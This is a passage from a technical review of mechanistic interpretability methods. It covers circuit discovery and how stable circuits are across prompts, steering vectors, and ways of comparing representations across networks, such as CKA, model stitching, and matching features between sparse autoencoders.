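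Transformers have symmetries beyond the reordering of heads in a layer. A researcher can also rotate the whole residual stream without affecting the output, if the surrounding weights are adjusted to match. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained two small GPT-2-style models and measured the barrier between them. Without alignment it was 4.35, so the worst mixture gave the correct next token roughly 77 times less probability than the originals did, on a geometric average. Matching the weights reduced the barrier to 1.57, and training an alignment specifically to make the mixtures perform well reduced it to 0.41. Much of the apparent difference between the two models was therefore in how their parts were arranged.

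Alignment can't reconcile networks whose solutions differ by more than the order of their neurons. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect, though ordinary training does not seem to produce such pairs. Aligning a group of networks is also harder than aligning two. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence concerns pairs. Network A may align with B under one ordering and with C under another, but averaging many networks requires a single ordering of each that works with all the others. The paper also reports that barriers between three networks shrink as the networks get wider, so aligning a group may be possible in some cases.

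A successful merger also does not prove that two networks are alike inside. Suppose the small network has four hidden units, and that one version uses the first two and another uses the last two, with all other weights at 0. Averaging their weights gives a network that computes x/2, and doubling its output restores x. No position has a working unit in both versions, but the merger works because the two computations run side by side without interfering.

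*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) describes this effect in real networks. Researchers can average very wide networks, such as those with 8,192 units per hidden layer, without aligning them if they rescale the outputs. Ito and colleagues also searched for orderings that keep two networks from interfering, which makes the effect possible at smaller widths. They added the weights of the reordered networks to merge one that recognised handwritten digits with one that recognised items of clothing. Because these networks had learned different tasks, the successful merger is poor evidence that they shared features.

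### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

The three failures are facts about averages, so they apply to brains and artificial networks alike, but researchers can avoid and detect them much more easily in networks. A person who repeats a task gets tired or learns from it, while a model with fixed weights can process a thousand versions of a prompt, each with one word changed, without any run affecting the next. Researchers can ablate any head in a model and then restore it exactly. They can also fine-tune an exact copy of the model and compare it with the original, whereas a neuroscientist can never see how the same brain would have developed without a particular experience.

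Researchers can also create new individuals. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks on the same task, whereas nobody can raise 400 people on identical experiences. They also ran the networks for much longer than the task required to see where their activity would settle, and they note that such information is not readily available in neuroscience. The advantage is smaller for the largest language models because each new training run is so expensive, and a researcher with complete access to such a model's weights may still have only one example of it.

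The analogy with brains is weakest for position. A location in the brain means largely the same thing in everyone. The visual cortex is at the back of the head, for instance, and a template can roughly align most people's brains, so a group map is blurred but recognisable. Attention head numbers have no shared meaning across models trained from different seeds, so averaging by number mixes unrelated heads, and the result can be much worse than a blurred map. Layers do have a fixed order, so a head's depth is less arbitrary than its number.

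A difference in position is weaker evidence of individuality in a network than in a brain. If a person's language patch is in an unusual place, that person's brain has a different layout, with different neighbours and wiring. But two networks can have all their heads in different positions within each layer and be otherwise identical. Researchers have to discount such differences before measuring how much two models differ.

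A head's number is more informative within a single training run, because each checkpoint develops from the one before. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* found that, at least for certain networks, a single reordering of units could align two runs at every step of their training. That would be unlikely if units regularly exchanged roles. A head's number may therefore be a reasonable guide to its role from one checkpoint to the next.

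## Does a circuit averaged over many prompts describe what a model does on one prompt?

A released model uses the same weights for every prompt, but different prompts may depend on different parts of it, so a circuit that is faithful on average can fail on single prompts, as Miller and colleagues found. Researchers who study prompts separately find that mostly the same attention heads and MLP blocks matter throughout a task, while the important neurons change from prompt to prompt. In some tasks, rewording the prompt also makes the model use a different mechanism. But two searches for the same circuit can return very different parts, so many apparent differences between prompts are only noise from the search.

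### How researchers build a circuit for a task

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit largely by hand. Most researchers now automate the search, and *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual steps. Researchers collect prompts for a task and pair each one with a corrupted copy. For each prompt, they score every edge (a connection from one component to a later one) by its effect on the answer. They then rank the edges by their average score across all the prompts and keep the smallest set of top edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%.

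Activation patching gives exact scores but needs a separate run for every edge. A common shortcut, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), estimates all the scores together. It multiplies the difference between an edge's activations on the two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the answer changes with the activation. It averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts to make the estimate more reliable.

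Averaging the scores hides how they vary between prompts. Suppose edge A scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, edge B does the opposite, and edge C scores 0.4 on every prompt. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. A researcher who keeps the top two edges gets a circuit of A and B, which never matter on the same prompt, and discards C, the only edge that matters on every prompt.

Faithfulness doesn't reveal such a mixture. Rai and colleagues measured it as

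(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. A score of 1 therefore matches the full model. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, using two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of the boxes.

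A circuit found on addition prompts scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit found on box prompts scored 0.60 on the box task and 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms. But when Rai and colleagues ran a single search on an equal mix of both prompts, they found a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. A researcher who saw only the scores would not have known that this circuit combined parts of two others.

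### Prompts that the model gets wrong

A circuit can also reproduce a model's correct answers without reproducing its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the names GPT-2 small chooses on IOI prompts with those chosen by four kinds of circuit, including the one Wang and colleagues published. With mean ablation, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

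The published circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.956, but it matched only 15.2% of the full model's errors. Choosing between the two names at random would have matched half. The circuits did worse than chance because they usually gave the right name where the full model gave the wrong one.

One reason is that errors are rare. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 225 of 26,000 test prompts, too few to affect an average much. But rarity is only part of the explanation. On a set of science questions, Google's Gemma-2 model answered 38% of the prompts used for the search incorrectly, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the right choices and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Errors also tend to be cases where the model only slightly preferred the wrong answer, so a small disturbance can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct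 answers, several gaps in other tasks shrank, but those on IOI remained.

Zhang and colleagues recovered the missing computations by adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the published circuit. On new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, and its agreement with the model on prompts the model got right fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

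### How much of a circuit recurs from prompt to prompt

Researchers can also build a circuit for each prompt and count how often the same parts recur. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for five models and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores, once using heads and MLP blocks as the units and again using single neurons from the MLP blocks.

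They then defined the task circuit S_P as the units that appear in at least P% of the prompt circuits. Their measure of consistency, Reuse@P, is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, averaged over prompts:

Reuse@P = average over all prompts i of |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

Here C_i is the circuit for prompt i, and the vertical bars denote the number of units. If three prompts have the circuits {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, only unit a appears in at least half of them. It makes up half of each circuit, so Reuse@50 is 50%.

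With EAP-IG scores, the median Reuse@50 was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but 3.9% for neurons. A prompt's circuit contained over 20,000 neurons, but only about a thousand of them were common to most prompts. That is still more than chance would produce. If each prompt's neurons were a random 10%, practically no neuron would appear in half of the circuits, and reuse would be zero. When a component had to appear in every prompt's circuit to count, average reuse for heads and blocks fell to 38.5%.

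The high figure for components is less informative than it seems, because the same components recur in other tasks. Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and compared the resulting loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. For component circuits, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the others. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. In one Llama model, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. A block may appear in every addition circuit because the model needs it for every task.

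A list of heads and blocks therefore covers most of what matters on a single prompt but barely distinguishes addition from answering science questions. Listing neurons instead distinguishes the two tasks but covers very little of what matters on any one prompt. A unit of intermediate size might do better, and Li and Subramani tried features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. In the one model they tested, features were about as specific to a task as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

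A different scoring method, relevance patching, gave a similar contrast, with median reuse of 78.4% for components and 4.5% for neurons. But the list of components depended more on the scoring method than on the task. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

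### When the wording changes the mechanism

IOI prompts come in two orders. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has ABBA order, where A is the indirect object, Mary, and B is John. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary" instead, it has BABA order. Circuit studies commonly pool prompts of both orders.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model got right. Their method starts from the heads that directly affect the answer. For each head, it finds a small set of signals from earlier components that the head needs in order to attend to the token it does. It then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals. Because these circuits include signals as well as components, two prompts can use the same heads and still have different circuits.

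In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order, and the 15 sentence templates made little difference. In Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size, the circuits formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording of the templates. Averaging over all IOI prompts would hide these groups, which differ between the two models.

The two groups in GPT-2 small shared many components, including head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the answer. But the signals that directed this head's attention were quite different. In BABA prompts, the answer is the second name, and four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". That signal can't pick out the answer in ABBA prompts, where the answer comes first, so the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure. The head copies the right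 name in both kinds of prompt, but a single account of how it finds the name would not describe both. The labels are tentative, since a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that passed a statistical check.

Rai and colleagues looked for such differences in four tasks. They wrote 32 variants that kept the task the same but changed its syntax, complexity or subject matter, and searched for a circuit on each variant. They then paired the variants and tested each one's circuit on the other's prompts. Of 136 pairs across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. One-way transfer may mean one mechanism contains the other. In one case, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not the reverse.

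They counted a transfer as failed only if the loss was larger than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. They did not estimate how much a circuit would change if they repeated the search, so some of the smaller failures could be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the largest failures. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth. Transfer got weaker as the positions got further apart, a pattern that noise from the search would not be expected to produce.

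If a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, researchers can group the prompts before averaging. Rai and colleagues clustered prompts by their edge scores, without using variant labels. The clustering largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs with no transfer. In the other pairs, circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so clustering seems to detect only the clearest differences.

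### Differences that come from the search

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts to measure how much each effect varies from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, so part of the variation comes from the model itself. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean because the approximation added noise.

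Averaging over more prompts reduces the error in an edge's mean score, but small remaining errors can still change the circuit. The last step of the search keeps only edges that score above a cut-off, so a tiny change in two averages can swap an edge just above it for one just below. Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts instead. A resampled set repeats some prompts and omits about a third of the originals, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, an overlap of 0.6 between circuits for two wordings would not show that the wording had changed the mechanism, because resampling alone can produce a similar overlap.

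The circuit found also depends on the search settings. Méloux and colleagues ran two versions of EAP-IG on the same task in one Llama model and got circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The overlap was 0.086, which works out to three shared edges, yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether differences between circuits matter. In its word-copying task, a model saw five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and had to produce the target. The team varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times per condition, with fresh words each time, in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

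In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. This difference was statistically reliable, and some edges appeared in only one band, which made the circuits look specialised. But 87 to 93% of the band-specific edges were found in just one of the three searches, while 57 to 82% of the edges shared by all five conditions were found in all three.

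The band-specific edges also improved accuracy on other bands nearly as much as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 on the band the edges came from and 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Adding the same number of random edges had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which edges were added.

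Whole circuits transferred less evenly between rare and common words. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found on common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits having more edges. In a second task, on subject-verb agreement, rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

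To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the later attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the later MLP blocks did the opposite. The team then ran their usual circuit search on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that are clearly separate, although mechanisms in an ordinary language model may be harder to tell apart.

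The word-copying result is consistent with the failures Rai and colleagues found. One of their four tasks was similar, asking a model to continue a repeated sequence, and circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of variants of that task. The failures to transfer in either direction came from IOI and entity binding. Whether one circuit serves all the prompts of a task seems to depend on the task.

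### Many circuits for one task

Even a search without noise might not find a unique circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. They found one set of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289, and GPT-2 solved every IOI prompt using either set with all other edges set to zero. The sets shared 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges in either set and about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share. Twenty searches without the penalty, from different random starting points, found 6,560 edges in total, of which only 20 appeared in every search.

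The results from Chen and colleagues show that each of the two sets is enough to do the task in isolation, but they don't establish that the intact model uses both. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that several mechanisms are active side by side in the normal model. When the researchers removed either set from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Most of the other set was still in place, so neither set can make up for the loss of the other.

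Chen and colleagues also found that pooling prompts can make edges seem indispensable when they are not. Three edges alone solved 86.7% of IOI prompts, and when the team excluded them from a search that pooled the two name orders, it could not find a circuit that solved more than 80%. When it searched on ABBA and BABA prompts separately, it found sparse circuits that worked well for each order without any of the three edges. The edges had seemed indispensable because the pooled search required one circuit to serve both orders, which Franco and colleagues had found to have different circuits in GPT-2 small.

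### Telling a real difference from noise

Two circuits may differ because the search is noisy, because several sets of edges work equally well, or because the model handles the prompts differently. The overlap between them can't distinguish these cases. In the 136 pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, the median overlap was 0.54 for circuits that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for those that transferred in only one.

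A researcher who suspects that a model treats two kinds of prompt differently should first repeat the circuit search several times on fresh prompts of the same kind, to measure how much circuits vary when the kind of prompt doesn't change. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping only the edges found in most of them.

The next step is to run each circuit on the other kind of prompt. If accuracy falls much more than it does between repeated searches on one kind, the difference is probably real. The circuits should be about the same size, because a larger one may transfer better just by including more edges. The researcher should also ablate every edge outside the circuit, because almost any circuit will seem to transfer if too much of the model is left intact. Many studies keep all the outputs of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit,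 and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of incomplete circuits by 22 to 85 percentage points.

A successful transfer doesn't prove that the computation is the same, since a head can receive different signals on different prompts, as head 9 in layer 9 does. Researchers can test for this by swapping activations instead of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last word of one prompt and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, almost as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is good evidence that the model represents the answer the same way for rare and common words. Nobody seems to have done the same kind of test for the two groups of IOI circuits that Franco and colleagues found, though the different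 signals and the misleading three-edge core both suggest that name order changes the computation in GPT-2 small.

### Steering vectors

Researchers also use averages to change what a model does. To make a steering vector, they take pairs of examples that differ in some behaviour, record the difference between the model's activations on the two examples in each pair, and average the differences. They then add this average to the model's activations on new prompts.

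A steering vector doesn't have the same effect on every input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors work better when the individual activation differences point in nearly the same direction as their average. When the directions vary more, the average effect is smaller and more inputs are "anti-steerable", meaning the vector pushes the model's behaviour the wrong way.

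*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared steering vectors for a particular task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the task's vector had an effect of 0.824, while the four comparison vectors had effects of at most 0.085. In a Qwen model, three comparison vectors had larger effects than the task's vector. When the labels were reassigned among the answers but the underlying task stayed the same, the models followed the new labels without steering. The vectors' effect did not reverse with the labels, and part of it remained tied to the old word, even where that word was now wrong.

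## How can parts of two networks be compared?

Researchers can compare two circuits within one model part by part, because head 9 in layer 9 is the same head on every prompt. When models are trained from different seeds, head numbers don't show which heads correspond, so researchers have to decide what counts as a match and how to measure similarity. These choices can determine the result. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that widely used measures disagree even about whether networks that differ only in seed learn similar representations.

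### What could make two heads the same

Trott proposes five ways in which attention heads in different models might correspond. Each allows a different kind of claim. The examples here use heads that attend to the previous token.

| Respect | Example claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Every model has heads that attend to the previous token. |
| Position | These heads are about halfway through each model's layers. |
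| Development | They appear after about 2 billion tokens of training. |
| Relation to other parts | They are in the layer just before the heads that use their output. |
| Configuration | Their weights lie in the same region of weight space in every model. |

Weight space has one dimension for each weight, so any setting of the weights is a point in it. A layer's position in a network can be absolute, such as layer 3, or relative, such as halfway through. If two models have different numbers of layers, the same absolute position can correspond to different relative positions.

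Trott regards function as the minimal standard. Two heads can be the same mechanism only if they do the same thing, though they might be in different positions. Similarity in the other respects can strengthen the case. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, relying on another head that attends to the previous token. Finding both heads connected in the same way in two networks is better evidence of a shared mechanism than finding either head alone.

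A claim can hold across networks in one respect but not in another. Trott found that previous-token heads in small language models trained from different seeds appeared at about the same time in training but in different places. Trott identified these heads only by where they attend, which doesn't establish their function, because a head can attend to a token without the model using what the head copies.

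### Pairing units

Suppose researchers want to know whether each neuron in one network has a counterpart in another. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, ran image-recognition networks on the same images and computed the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the other:

r(a, b) = E[(a − μ_a)(b − μ_b)] / (σ_a σ_b)

Here a and b are the two units' activations, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and E is the average over all images. A correlation of 1 means the activations rise and fall together exactly.

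Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a unit that is always ten times as active as another correlates perfectly with it. It can miss nonlinear relationships, although Li and colleagues got similar pairings with a measure that captures those too. The choice of inputs matters more, because detectors for two different things will correlate if those things always occur together. Even a perfect correlation doesn't show that later layers use the two units for the same purpose.

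For features, which are directions, researchers usually compute the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has two vectors. Its encoder vector determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and its decoder vector is the direction it contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds that activation. Comparing two latents by the cosine similarity of their vectors requires no inputs, but it is only meaningful if both vectors use the same coordinates. This is true for autoencoders trained on the same layer of one model, but generally not for autoencoders trained on different models.

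With either measure, the result is a table of scores, and researchers still have to decide which units to pair. This table compares three units of network A with three of network B:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Best matching takes the highest score in each row. A1 and A2 both get B1, A3 gets B2, and the average is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.83. One-to-one matching gives each unit a different partner and uses the pairing with the highest total, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for an average of (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6. Best matching also depends on which network one starts from. Starting from B, the average falls to (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3)/3 = 0.67, because no unit in A closely resembles B3.

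Either method can mislead. Best matching from A's side hides that B3 has no counterpart. One-to-one matching makes A2 look unique to A, although it closely resembles B1. Li and colleagues suggest that if one network uses six units to represent faces and the other uses five, one-to-one matching will pair one of the six with an almost unrelated unit, even if both networks represent the same range of faces.

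The choice seems to matter less for sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that the choice barely changed the proportion of latents they counted as shared. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of features that the two methods matched.

### Cut-offs and chance matches

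Researchers need a cut-off to turn scores into a statement such as "40% of features are shared". Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors give it the same partner, and both cosines are at least 0.7. Their scores fell into a high group and a low group, which gave them some justification for a dividing line. But a pair at 0.69 is hardly different from one at 0.71, and other researchers count differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best match, the fraction of best matches above 0.7, and a stricter count like that of Paulo and Belrose. In the table above, 100% of A's units are shared at a cut-off of 0.7 with best matching, and 67% with one-to-one matching.

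Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are only moderately aligned. The angle between them is about 46 degrees, and only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

Best matches improve by chance as the number of candidates grows. Two random directions in a space of 64 dimensions have an average cosine of 0, but if a researcher compares one direction with 512 random candidates, the best of them will have a cosine of about 0.37 on average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse the same problem in searches for the most similar pair of layers. If chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, the expected best of M of them is at most

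μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. The increase is slow, but the searches are large. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks can look more alike merely because researchers had more pairs to choose from.

### Comparing whole layers

Researchers can avoid pairing units by comparing entire layers. The most popular measure for this is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for neural networks. Its usual, linear form is

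CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the two layers' activations, with a row for each input, a column for each neuron, and each column's mean subtracted. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Equivalently, one can make a table for each layer of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then take the cosine between the two tables. CKA is therefore high when inputs that one network represents similarly are also similar in the other.

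Reordering the neurons, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one number doesn't change CKA. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately didn't extend this to every reversible linear transformation. When a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, some such transformation can turn almost any set of activations into any other, so a measure unaffected by all of them couldn't distinguish those sets.

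CKA can find corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds, but not reliably in every architecture. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) trained ten convolutional networks and ten transformers on the same images. For each layer of one network, they used CKA to find the most similar layer in another network of the same type. That layer was at the same depth in 96% of cases for convolutional networks, but only 35% for transformers.

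CKA can be low even for layers that are nearly identical. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving one input's activation far enough from the rest can bring CKA close to zero, even if tens of thousands of others stay the same. They also shifted the activations for a whole class of images in a direction that didn't affect a simple classifier. CKA quickly fell to almost zero, although the classifier still sorted over 90% of the images correctly. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations has a similar effect.

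High scores can be just as misleading. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network and an untrained one, although the filters in those layers looked completely different. They also retrained a network to produce whatever pattern of CKA scores they wanted between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% when they made all the layers similar according to CKA, and 85.4% when they made them different. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce particular CKA scores, but the experiment shows that the scores can be only loosely related to what a network does.

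CKA can also overstate the similarity of wide layers. If two layers of d neurons each have unrelated random activations, their CKA over n inputs averages about d/(n + d). With 1,000 neurons per layer, they would score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and 0.09 on 10,000. A finding that larger models are more alike could therefore reflect only their width, unless the researchers used many more inputs than neurons or corrected for the effect. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes one such correction.

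### Stitching networks together

A more practical test is to put part of one network into another and see if it works. In model stitching, researchers take the early layers of network f and the late layers of network g and connect them with a simple map T, usually a linear transformation plus a constant. For an input x, the combined network computes

g_late(T(f_early(x)))

They keep both networks fixed and train only T. If the combination is about as accurate as g, they conclude that the two layers are compatible.

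The results depend greatly on how T is trained. The usual method trains T to make the combined network's answers as accurate as possible. Balogh and Jelasity tested this method by stitching layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. The method found this in only 64% of cases for the convolutional networks and 24% for the transformers. They attribute this to T learning to produce activations that are unlike any the late layers normally receive but still lead to the right answers. When they instead trained T to reproduce g's own activations, by minimising the distance between T(f_early(x)) and g_early(x), every layer was most similar to itself.

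Compatible layers may not contain the same kind of information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise plain colours and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. They assigned each colour to a digit and stitched the early layers of the colour network to the late layers of the digit network. The combined network reached 100% accuracy on the colour images, which contained no digits, while the digit network reached 99.0% on its own task. Ten clusters of random noise, one for each digit, could also replace a network's early layers. The stitching map T probably only had to move ten distinct groups of activations to regions that the late layers already assigned to different digits.

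Successful stitching is therefore weak evidence that two networks rely on the same features. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes this to the standard test not accounting for which input changes each network is insensitive to. A failure to stitch is also hard to interpret, because the researchers may not have found a good enough T.

### Comparing the effects of ablation

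Researchers can also ablate a part of one network and its supposed counterpart in the other, then compare the damage. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for pairs of matched features from two autoencoders trained on the same image network. If ablating the first feature changes the network's output by δ, and ablating its match changes it by δ′, the error is

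ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where both sums run over the test images. Li accepted a match if ε was at most 0.25. A feature whose removal changes the output in the right way but only half as much would just pass.

This test detects differences that cosine similarity can't. Li made copies of the autoencoders in which every feature kept its decoder vector but responded to the inputs of some other feature. Every pair had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, and none passed. The reason is clear from the same error measured at the layer where the ablation takes place, before later layers process the change:

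1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how closely the features' activations agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is small only if all three are close to 1. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the features are active on exactly the same inputs. Many pairs that count as shared under the usual cut-off would therefore be poor substitutes for each other.

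Both of Li's autoencoders belonged to one network, so the outputs were directly comparable. For two language models with the same vocabulary, researchers could instead compare changes in the logits, but they would still have to allow for compensation. For example, ablating a name mover head in GPT-2 small understates its usual contribution because backup heads partly make up for the loss. If only one of two networks has such backups, heads that do the same job will seem to differ in importance. Researchers would also need to compare how the output changes as well as how much, because two heads can matter equally while doing different things.

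### Features in rotated coordinates

Two networks could have the same features and still not match when their directions are compared. Suppose network A represents "plural" as the direction (1, 0) and "past tense" as (0, 1), while network B represents them as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). B's directions are A's, rotated by about 53 degrees. The two "plural" directions have a cosine of 0.6, which is below the usual cut-off for a match. A's "past tense" has a cosine of 0.8 with B's "plural", so a researcher would accept a match between two unrelated features.

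Separately trained transformers can differ in this way because rotating the residual stream needn't change the output. Researchers can correct for it with a method called orthogonal Procrustes. They run both networks on the same inputs, collect the activations in tables X and Y, and find the rotation R (reflections are allowed too) that minimises

‖XR − Y‖

McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that such rotations account for most of the apparent difference between transformers trained from different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one of nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and used it to rebuild the activations of the others. McCann measured the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. It averaged between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer, so the autoencoder often did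 worse than guessing the mean. After rotation, it averaged between 0.85 and 0.99. A tiny transformer trained to keep track of nested brackets gave similar results.

These results are good evidence that the networks use different coordinates, but weaker evidence that they have the same features. In the bracket model, the autoencoder reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Activations from other seeds scored only slightly higher after rotation, at 0.98 to 0.99. Much of the improvement from rotation could therefore come from aligning the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not individual features correspond.

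A more direct test is whether the same latent becomes active on the same text. In Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's activity in two models was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards. Most of the variation in when latents were active was still unexplained. Ablation effects didn't carry over well either. In the bracket model, McCann aligned the networks' weights as closely as possible and used the effect of ablating each component in one network to predict the effect in another. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.69.

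Another result is hard to reconcile with the theory. McCann reports that the fitted rotations look completely random. Yet the decoder vectors of autoencoders trained on different Pythia models had best matches averaging 0.91 to 0.93 without any rotation. A random rotation should have scrambled these vectors too, leaving best matches below 0.2, as expected for random directions in a space of that size. The vectors may have matched because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and kept some resemblance to them. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind used one seed for all the autoencoders in its Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect this explains some of the matches that other researchers found between layers. McCann doesn't say whether the Pythia autoencoders shared a seed.

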